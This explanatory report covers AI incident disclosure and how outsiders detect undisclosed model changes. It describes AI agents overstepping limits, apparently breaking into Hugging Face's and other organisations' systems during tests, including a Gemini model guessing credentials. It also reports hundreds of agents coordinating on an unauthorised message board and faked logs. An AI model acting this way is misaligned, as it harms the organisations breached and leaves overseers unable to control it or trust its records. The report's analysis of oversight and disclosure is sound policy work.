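If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, they would have shortened the deadline to 72 hours, but OpenAI could still have made the same argument about the definition. Arnold and Llerena see a deeper problem in making the duty to report depend on deception and increased risk. A company may need a long investigation to establish either, yet reports are meant to bring such information to light.

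### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to investigate the attack and study how the agents behaved and worked together. They found that around 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Without this access, the public might not have learned about the faked logs.

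But OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the irregular activity in May. At the company's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine:

- how effective OpenAI's safeguards against such an incident were
- how far its security had failed
- how well it had investigated and repaired the problem

The resulting report is therefore much better evidence about the agents than about the company, and readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests earlier. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had not really addressed "OpenAI's organizational failures". By contrast, Cruise's outside lawyers examined what the company's staff knew about its 2023 robotaxi crash and when.

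SB 53 gave the investigators no right to see anything, so OpenAI could set the terms of their access. The public would have learned even less from a compulsory report to the state, because a developer can satisfy the law with a few confidential sentences. Arnold and Llerena credit OpenAI with summarising the attack voluntarily, and warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

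### How long other companies waited

Three other cases became public between July and September 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. One of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Google confirmed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

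A dash in the table marks a date that the accounts cited in this section do not give.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had already detected the attack | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | The agents acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test |
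| Anthropic and three organisations | In tests dating back to April | — | — | 30 July | A testing partner's error gave the model real internet access |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | — | About a month before the notice | An email to a general public inbox | By 23 September | OpenAI had waited to complete its internal investigation |
| Google and three companies | — | — | — | 18 September, after a press enquiry | The model treated the companies' systems as part of the test |

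Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the dates for Anthropic. If the first breach happened in April, at least three months passed before the public heard of it. But Anthropic may not have known for most of that time, since the error happened at Irregular, its testing partner, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Nobody can calculate how long Anthropic itself delayed without knowing when it discovered the breach.

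Google's delay is also hard to measure. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. They don't specify whether the two months began with the hack or with Google's discovery of it. Either way, nearly two months before 18 September is late July, when OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing their own incidents, so Google had a clear example to follow.

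*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's explanation that Gemini guessed credentials it took to be within the scope of the test. This and the error at Irregular explain why the hack happened, but not the silence about it.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. Its month-long delay was about twice as long as California would allow for a critical safety incident and ten times as long as New York would. Waiting to establish the facts is also hard to justify under these laws, because all three states let a developer amend its report later. OpenAI also didn't need a month to find the right person to contact in the Australian government, even if it needed that long to understand the breach.

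The state laws require a developer to inform officials, not the organisation that its model has hacked, so they would not have helped the victims directly. Other laws fill only part of this gap. All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal data, according to a Reuters explainer published by CNA in September. In the Hugging Face case, that duty would fall most naturally on Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered. Most of the known attacks did not expose personal data, according to Fischer and Presta.

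Listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. A company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent, could reasonably conclude that a break-in at three other firms was not material.

These four cases are not a complete count. Mission Local reports that Meta has also disclosed incidents, and that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not made public. In July, KQED warned that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not prove they had no incidents. Google and Meta have since acknowledged some.

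### The EU's inquiry

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but the law may not have required it to. Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because it did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI's promises under the Code of Practice may therefore have been stricter than the law.

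OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeats this account but notes that The Next Web had not independently verified it.

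Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, less than a month after gaining its enforcement powers. In some, it asked leading developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described these subjects in a speech on 14 October but did not name the recipients. Bloomberg dates the requests about the hacks to October. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. The August and October dates may therefore refer to different requests.

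These requests are binding, and a company that gives misleading or incomplete answers can be fined. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

#### Does the AI Act cover models under test?

The act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that it therefore doesn't cover the companies' tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the act, agree that the rules don't apply to the testing phase. They regard this as a gap that leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

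The Commission rejects that view. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier maintains that it can enforce the act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Another official, cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, accepts that the rules don't apply during a test, but argues that they start to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

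Under the second version, the act applies only once a model has escaped, so it did not require the developer to contain the model beforehand. The Commission could then punish a late report more easily than poor precautions, even though better precautions would have done more than a prompt report to protect Hugging Face.

The Commission has two better arguments. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Also, only one of the two models that Arnold and Llerena name was unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, an exclusion for models not yet on the market would be a weak defence for the tests that used it.

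No court has ruled on the question, but a formal case may open soon. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

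A formal investigation would also test the AI Office's capacity. It has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few for the risks they oversee.

### Inquiries in the United States

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to Mission Local. The emergency office's opinion on the reporting threshold does not necessarily end his investigation, because even if the attack was not a critical safety incident, a large developer could have violated SB 53 by breaking its own safety framework or making misleading statements about it.

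The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CNA explains that these could include hiding known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack did not prompt it (Axios, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026).

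Prosecutors would find it harder to bring a hacking case. The main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta argue that no person is clearly responsible when an AI agent acts by itself. CNA describes how prosecutors might get around this by arguing that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. The irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May would be very important to that argument, but it falls outside the period that METR and Redwood examined.

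## How can outsiders find a change that was not disclosed?

Outsiders can find an undisclosed change by testing a product repeatedly or by hearing about it from someone who knows. Repeated testing is good at finding changes that affect many answers but much worse at finding rare effects, and it can't reach models that a company uses only internally.

### Asking the same questions again

Most chatbots choose each word partly at random, so two different answers to the same question don't prove that the model has changed. A tester has to ask many questions, ask them again later, and work out whether chance could plausibly explain the differences between the two sets of answers.

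Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of a researcher's medical questions, and the researcher wants to be able to notice a rise to 15%. The number of questions needed in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new refusal rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The answer is about 680 questions before the change and another 680 after it. A jump from 10% to 30% would take only about 60 each time. The formula treats the two sets as unrelated, so a researcher who reuses the same questions may need somewhat fewer.

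Machines can be easier to test because physical measurements often vary less. Suppose a warehouse measures how far its robot travels after a stop signal, and the results have a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. If an update adds 5 centimetres to that distance, fewer than ten measurements each before and after the update would usually reveal the change.

To find an undisclosed change, outsiders have to start testing before it happens. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that researchers can't go back and find out how a model would have answered a question that nobody asked it at the time. They therefore want continuous monitoring instead of occasional audits.

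Interest in this kind of testing grew after a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that those were openly different versions.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, looked for changes in AI models whose names had stayed the same. The experiment used 248,400 requests over 13 months, asking models to act as venture capitalists and judge start-up pitches that differed only in the founder's name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name by the same route a year later. That model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk by about a fifth. An employer or investor relying on the 2025 audit would therefore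 have overestimated the bias.

### AI Watchman

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a public monitoring system described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. It asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, such as gun policy. Encyclopedia articles seldom contain anything dangerous, so a refusal may indicate how the developer restricts the subject. The system checks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot about every two weeks, and OpenAI's separate moderation filter every week. DeepSeek receives the pages in English and Chinese.

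The system confirmed OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less than GPT-4.1. It also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September.

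These percentages are based on few pages. GPT-5's 20% came from two refusals, which implies that the abortion category has only ten pages. If two refusals were randomly distributed among twenty answers, ten before and ten after, both would be in the later group about 24% of the time. AI Watchman also sorts its topics into 52 categories, so anyone who tested each at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms per round.

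Dai and colleagues therefore sent some of the GPT-4.1 requests another 100 times each. The model explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times, but it never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased. Their evidence would be stronger if they had also made 100 requests per page before the increase. Metaxa, who helped build AI Watchman, and Engler report that GPT-5's refusal rate returned to normal a week later.

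AI Watchman detects refusals by looking for set phrases, and the researchers needed an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. It doesn't count answers that appear to comply but don't. For example, DeepSeek sometimes replaced a passage about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position. It queries the models through the API, so it could miss a change that OpenAI made only in ChatGPT. Running it weekly for a year would cost roughly $11,000 to $14,000, and repeating every request often enough to measure the random variation could cost a hundred times as much.

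### Detecting a changed or substituted model

Other methods look only for signs that something has changed, without interpreting the answers, which makes them far cheaper. Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to each candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model). They compared the average log probabilities from one day to the next.

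The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. To avoid false alarms, they counted only shifts that were very large compared with each endpoint's usual fluctuations. They detected none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI, and 34 of the 37 involved models whose weights are public. The company hosting such a model can still alter how it runs, although users might expect these models to be especially stable. The 37 changes remain unconfirmed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

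In controlled tests, the method gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one about 91.5% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by using only the words a model returns. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always produce the same first word, but a few leave two words almost exactly tied, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The researchers send five such prompts three times each per check. If nothing has changed, a prompt with two evenly tied words will return the same word all three times in a quarter of checks, and all five prompts will do so in only about one check in 1,000.

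In controlled tests, this method was nearly as accurate as using log probabilities, ranking the altered model higher about 90% of the time. The researchers then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog directly confirms one of them, when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

A dishonest provider might use a cheaper model for only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The tester runs the advertised model locally and scores how surprising each returned answer would be coming from that model. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first corrects for an overall shift. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

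With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged an honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting where the substitute was an older version of the same model, the test never caught it when it wrote 10% of the answers, and caught it only 7% of the time when it wrote a quarter of them. False alarms also matter when cheating is rare. If 5 of 100 providers cheat and the test catches them all, a 6.9% false alarm rate would mean it also flags six or seven honest providers.

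The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids recognisable patterns in its requests, to keep a provider from spotting them and sending them to the genuine model. In *API-TAIL*, an adapted version caught none of the 10% substitutions, though TokenRhythm was comparing a rival method with its own. Both tests require a local copy of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use them to check a model such as Claude, whose weights are secret.

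### What testing can miss

If a safeguard affects a share p of requests, the probability of meeting it at least once in n random requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard affects 0.05% of requests, a tester needs to send about 6,000 requests to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. For Claude Fable 5's hidden limit, which Anthropic estimated to affect 0.03% of requests, the tester would need about 10,000. A tester who recognises only one in ten weakened answers would need ten times as many requests, or about 60,000 in the first case, to have the same chance of noticing the safeguard.

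The formula assumes that the tester draws requests at random from ordinary traffic, which only the company can see. A tester who correctly guesses what triggers a safeguard can find it with far fewer requests, but one who chooses requests poorly might never find it. For example, AI Watchman could resubmit its encyclopedia pages for years without triggering a limit on help with training AI models.

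A test also can't establish why a model changed. The log probability method reacts to new hardware as well as to new training. The abortion refusals coincided with the Texas bill, but Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that such data can't prove a causal link. Establishing the reason requires the company's records or an account from its staff. Outsiders can't test internal models at all, so no outside monitor could have queried the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

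Providers can also make testing harder, deliberately or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI stopped accepting requests sent through the intermediary OpenRouter that asked GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 tokens (words or parts of words) of output. This blocked the cheapest log probability test on OpenRouter, though OpenAI still accepted such requests through its own API. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers' terms of service restricted benchmarking or competitive uses in ways that could discourage independent evaluation.

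### Is the published prompt the one in use?

When a company publishes its system prompt, outsiders can read it, but they usually can't confirm that the chatbot receives that text. xAI's record of Grok's prompts, for example, was incomplete. Abraham and Bucknall did not try to measure the content of system prompts, because outsiders can't inspect the ones in use.

Outsiders can compare the dates when a chatbot's behaviour changed with the dates in the published record, which is a better check than asking the chatbot for its prompt. If the behaviour changes on a day with no new entry, the record may be incomplete, or the company may have changed something else. If the behaviour stays the same after a new entry, the company may not have deployed the new prompt, or the edit may have been too small to detect.

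Stronger proof needs the company's help. An auditor with access to the servers could compare the running prompt with the published one at unannounced times. Cryptographic methods can prove that a particular model produced an answer, and could in principle cover the prompt too. But according to Chauvin and colleagues, one such method takes several minutes to produce a proof even for a fairly small model, which is too slow for a chatbot. Without such checks, outsiders have to trust the company that the published prompt is the one it uses.

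### Employees, journalists and affected third parties

Employees can reveal things that testing can't, such as the reason for a change and whether managers knew its risks. They can also lose their jobs, as Robert Gruendel alleges he did at Figure AI after complaining about its robots. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred a frontier developer from retaliating against covered employees who report that it has broken the act's disclosure rules, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. Developers also can't use contracts to forbid such reports.

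Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The act's protection has three large gaps:

- It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who edits system prompts may not qualify, and an outside contractor does not.
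- It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues, but not to journalists or the public.
- It leaves out most harms to individuals. A covered employee who reported that the company had secretly removed a promised filter on biological weapons would probably have protection. One who reported that an update had made a chatbot dangerously flattering might not.

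California's general whistleblower law partly fills the first gap because it protects employees in any job who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. It doesn't help much when the undisclosed change was legal.

People with a professional connection to an AI developer, including contractors, can report to the EU's AI Office through an anonymous inbox. They can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. An employer might still guess who wrote the report if only a few people knew about the change. The EU's whistleblower directive prohibits retaliation, but an engineer working in San Francisco probably can't rely on it. The directive protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier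 report.

Journalists can press a company for an answer even when they can't compel one, as *The Wall Street Journal* did with Google over Gemini's break-ins. Campaign groups do similar work with documents, as the Midas Project does with Watchtower. Affected third parties may notice an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did, but they often can't tell which model or version was responsible.

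The AI Office gives these outsiders less help than it gives insiders. Its general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A separate channel covers those duties, but only businesses that build AI systems on someone else's model can use it, and they must identify themselves. Researchers who detected an undisclosed change to GPT-5 would have no formal way to complain to the AI Office about the model unless they also built a product on it.

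## What is the case for making disclosure mandatory?

Outside testing and tip-offs reveal only some of the changes that companies don't disclose. Supporters of mandatory disclosure make five main arguments. Some of these imply that it would reduce injuries, and researchers have looked for similar effects where governments already require disclosure, notably of restaurant hygiene and data breaches.

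### Five arguments

People plan around how a system behaves. A warehouse company sets its scanners to suit the speed of its robots, and a software business tests its product against one version of a model. The maker owes notice to users and to businesses that build on its system if it can change that behaviour without their noticing and they could protect themselves if they knew. Preferably, it should notify them before the change takes effect. This argument supports notice of modifications, whether they loosen or tighten a limit. It gives less support to incident reports, except where an incident shows that the system never behaved as its users believed. A large customer can demand notice in a contract, so a law matters most to people who can't bargain, such as a chatbot subscriber or a warehouse worker.

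Regulators usually know much less than developers about what has changed and what the tests found. Arnold and Llerena argue for compulsory incident reports largely because of this gap. They add that reports of real events could settle some political disagreements about AI as well as factual ones. California's legislators had a similar problem with SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), quotes a warning that early action on thin evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Compulsory disclosure is a middle course, because it produces evidence before the state decides whether to restrict anything. This argument supports both notices and incident reports, but only to a regulator, who could keep them confidential.

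A third argument is that companies can learn from one another's failures. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. A company seldom gains by telling competitors about its mistakes, even if they are likely to repeat them. Different AI developers' systems can also fail in similar ways. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The argument supports requiring companies to report incidents, especially near misses, to other makers, perhaps through a body that removes the names. It supports requiring notice of a modification mainly when the modification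 is a repair that other makers may need.

The prospect of disclosure might also make a company more careful before it changes anything. Suppose that extra testing costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a harmful update from 10% to 4%. If customers learn of a harmful update, the company loses $50 million in business. When it may stay silent, and customers have a 30% chance of finding out anyway, the testing saves it on average

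0.06 × 0.3 × $50 million = $0.9 million

so the testing isn't worth its cost. If the company has to disclose every harmful update, the saving rises to 0.06 × $50 million, or $3 million, and testing pays. This argument supports both kinds of disclosure. The company must make them to someone whose reaction it fears, such as its customers or an agency that can withdraw a permit.

Finally, voluntary disclosure can penalise the candid company. If one developer reports all ten of its incidents and a rival reports two out of twenty, the candid developer looks five times as dangerous as its rival, though it is half as dangerous. Disclosing a change can have the same effect, as Anthropic found when it documented the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5. The argument therefore supports both notices and incident reports, which have to be public because the public makes the unfair comparison. It is also the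 most direct argument for compulsion, because a law would require every company to do what some would presumably do without one.

The argument from reliance is partly about fairness. A warehouse company arguably deserves to know that its robots have become faster, even if nobody gets hurt. But the claims that disclosure deters carelessness and spreads lessons are predictions about safety, and the evidence for them is weaker than supporters often suggest.

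### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade card after each hygiene inspection. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but diners rarely saw the results. Some cities in the county immediately required restaurants to display the card in the window, while others let owners decide, at least for a time.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had not affected revenue before the cards. Scores might have risen only because inspectors had become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records and found that admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California.

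That last result became one of the most influential in the study of disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) counted nearly 30 jurisdictions that had since adopted grading. Officials or commentators had cited the finding on illness in 61% of the policy debates the paper identified.

Ho and colleagues could reproduce the result, but it no longer held when they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the state. The longer record showed a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California in the mid-1990s, which investigators traced mainly to contaminated eggs. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles but by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade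 restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the other Southern California counties, they found a similar apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy during those years.

There was also a statistical problem. Jin and Leslie compared foodborne illness with other digestive illness, which grades should not affect, both in Los Angeles and elsewhere. The effect of grading is then

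(change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

Ho and colleagues measure the changes in logarithms, so that −0.19 is a fall of about 17%. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, their rounded figures give

(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

which is practically nothing. The original model gives −0.28 on the same data, because it assumes that both kinds of illness followed one trend in the comparison counties. In fact foodborne illness was falling there while other digestive illness was rising, so the model underestimated how far foodborne illness had fallen without grades. If the comparison is the whole of the rest of California, correcting this mistake shrinks the estimated effect but doesn't eliminate it. It becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero once the researchers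 add campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They acknowledged that the fall in illness in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have led restaurants in nearby counties to improve too. That could have happened, but the end of the outbreak better explains why illness in both Los Angeles and Orange County was already falling by 1996, two years before the first grade card.

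Nobody has shown that the grades failed. Ho and colleagues also found that better-designed studies lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect on illness. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and other evidence suggests that diners respond to hygiene information. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. Restaurants that received a prominent alert were also less likely to get a second one.

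The Los Angeles case is even less conclusive about whether disclosure has to be compulsory. Jin and Leslie found only small differences in hygiene between restaurants that had to display the card and those that could choose. A standard card may have been enough to make restaurants disclose. But most cities that began with voluntary display soon made it compulsory, so owners may have been preparing for the new rule.

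### Letters about stolen data

Between 2003 and 2018, all 50 US states passed laws requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their personal data. People who are notified can close an account or freeze their credit report, and a company that wants to avoid having to notify them may improve its security. The laws are therefore a test of both the reliance and deterrence arguments.

States adopted breach disclosure laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, could compare changes in states that had a law with those in states that did not yet have one. Using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. A manuscript version of the study gives 5.7%, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 10%. An earlier version,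 with data only up to 2007, found about 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

Some details in the manuscript should make a legislator cautious. The benefit appeared about a year after a law took effect, but not at six months or eighteen. Stricter laws did no better than lenient ones. The researchers suggest that people took precautions for a while and then began to ignore the letters. The complaints also cover every kind of identity theft, including from stolen wallets. If about 35% of identity theft starts with a company's data, as one survey they cite found, then cutting the total by 6% would mean preventing about one in six of those thefts, which is a lot to expect from a letter, even if companies also improved their security.

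Later researchers disagree. Greenwood and Vaaler, in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in the misuse of data over the longer term. Their count of breaches is hard to interpret because a law that makes companies report more breaches could hide a real decline. This problem affects the result on misuse less. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled".

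Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, suggests that the results are mixed because the laws contain different provisions. He used synthetic control, which compares each state's identity-theft rate after its law with the rate in a weighted blend of other states that had followed the same path before the law.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
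| Basic notice to the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notice to the state attorney general | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit-reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| A deadline for notifying people | −9.3% |
| A right for consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Notice when thieves take encrypted data along with the key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches that the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

The increase in the last row is surprising. People who received more notices may have become more alert and reported more thefts, although Kesari doubts this because he found little evidence that notices increase reporting. His data also covered only about twenty years, and many victims never report these crimes.

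Some of these estimates depend on the method. Sullivan and Maniff's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (Kansas City Fed, 2016) used a conventional regression on data up to 2015 and reached the opposite conclusion about deadlines, encryption and the low-risk exemption. But both studies found that identity theft falls when companies must also inform state regulators and credit agencies. This is probably the most useful result in the literature for a law on AI or robots, because it supports informing an organisation that can act on the information as well as the individuals at risk.

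### Confidential reports in aviation

The TWA crash led the FAA to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the system since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports.

NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, may phone the person who filed a report for more details. They then remove everything that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it normally does not penalise a person who reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must have had a clean record for the previous five years. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards, publishes a monthly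 bulletin, and lets anyone search the anonymised reports.

People have sent in more than two million reports, which shows that they trust the system but not that it prevents crashes. The number of reports depends both on how many mistakes happen and on what share of them people report:

reports = mistakes × share reported

Suppose crews make 100,000 mistakes in a year and report 10% of them, so NASA receives 10,000 reports. If better training then halves the mistakes and growing trust raises the reported share to 40%, NASA receives 20,000 reports. The number of reports has doubled although flying has become safer, but it could also double because flying had become more dangerous.

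Fatal accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but so much else has improved that nobody can tell how much of the progress is due to the reports. In the mid-1970s, for example, the FAA also began to require airliners to carry an alarm that sounds when they fly too close to the ground. The reporting system covers the whole country, so researchers have no comparison group like the states that were slow to pass breach laws. The best evidence comes from single hazards, such as a confusing chart that someone corrects after several crews complain.

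The system is also voluntary, so even proof that it saved lives would not show that disclosure should be mandatory. US rules separately require aircraft operators to report accidents and certain serious incidents. These mandatory reports mostly concern events that are hard to hide, whereas the voluntary system's protected reports reveal mistakes that only the crew may know about.

### Reports that stayed out of sight

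A regulator can also collect reports without giving them to the people who need them. US law requires makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, which normally puts the reports in a public database. From the late 1990s, the agency let some makers send periodic summaries of problems it considered well understood, and it left the summaries out of the database. The summaries saved staff from reading thousands of similar reports one at a time.

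In March 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that device makers had filed reports of at least 1.1 million incidents in a hidden FDA database since 2016. For surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked the public database before choosing a stapler would have seen less than 1% of the reports. The FDA closed the hidden reporting programme in 2019 and released its records of more than five million incidents. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal use to a higher risk class with stricter requirements.

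The companies had told the regulator what the rules required, so the failure was that their reports were not published sooner. No one can calculate how many injuries earlier publication would have prevented, because surgeons might have kept using the same staplers, with or without more care. But hospitals didn't know the reports existed, so they could not learn from them.

### When disclosure is likely to work

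These cases suggest that mandatory disclosure is most likely to improve safety when recipients can act on the information, compare it with other information, and expect to receive it because companies would be worse off withholding it.

AI users can often do little about a change. A person told that a chatbot has changed can check its answers more carefully or stop using it, but usually can't keep the old version. A business that builds on the model can retest its own product. The EU's AI Office can demand corrective measures, though its staff is small. Arnold and Llerena worry about reports that stay with a state agency with limited authority, and they criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of internal models. They want this information to reach federal officials, who would have to deal with a threat to national security. Recipients of disclosures about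 cars and medical devices can do more. NHTSA can order a recall, and a hospital can stop using a device. A factory can also act on a robot maker's notice, but no US agency is entitled to receive one for each safety-relevant update.

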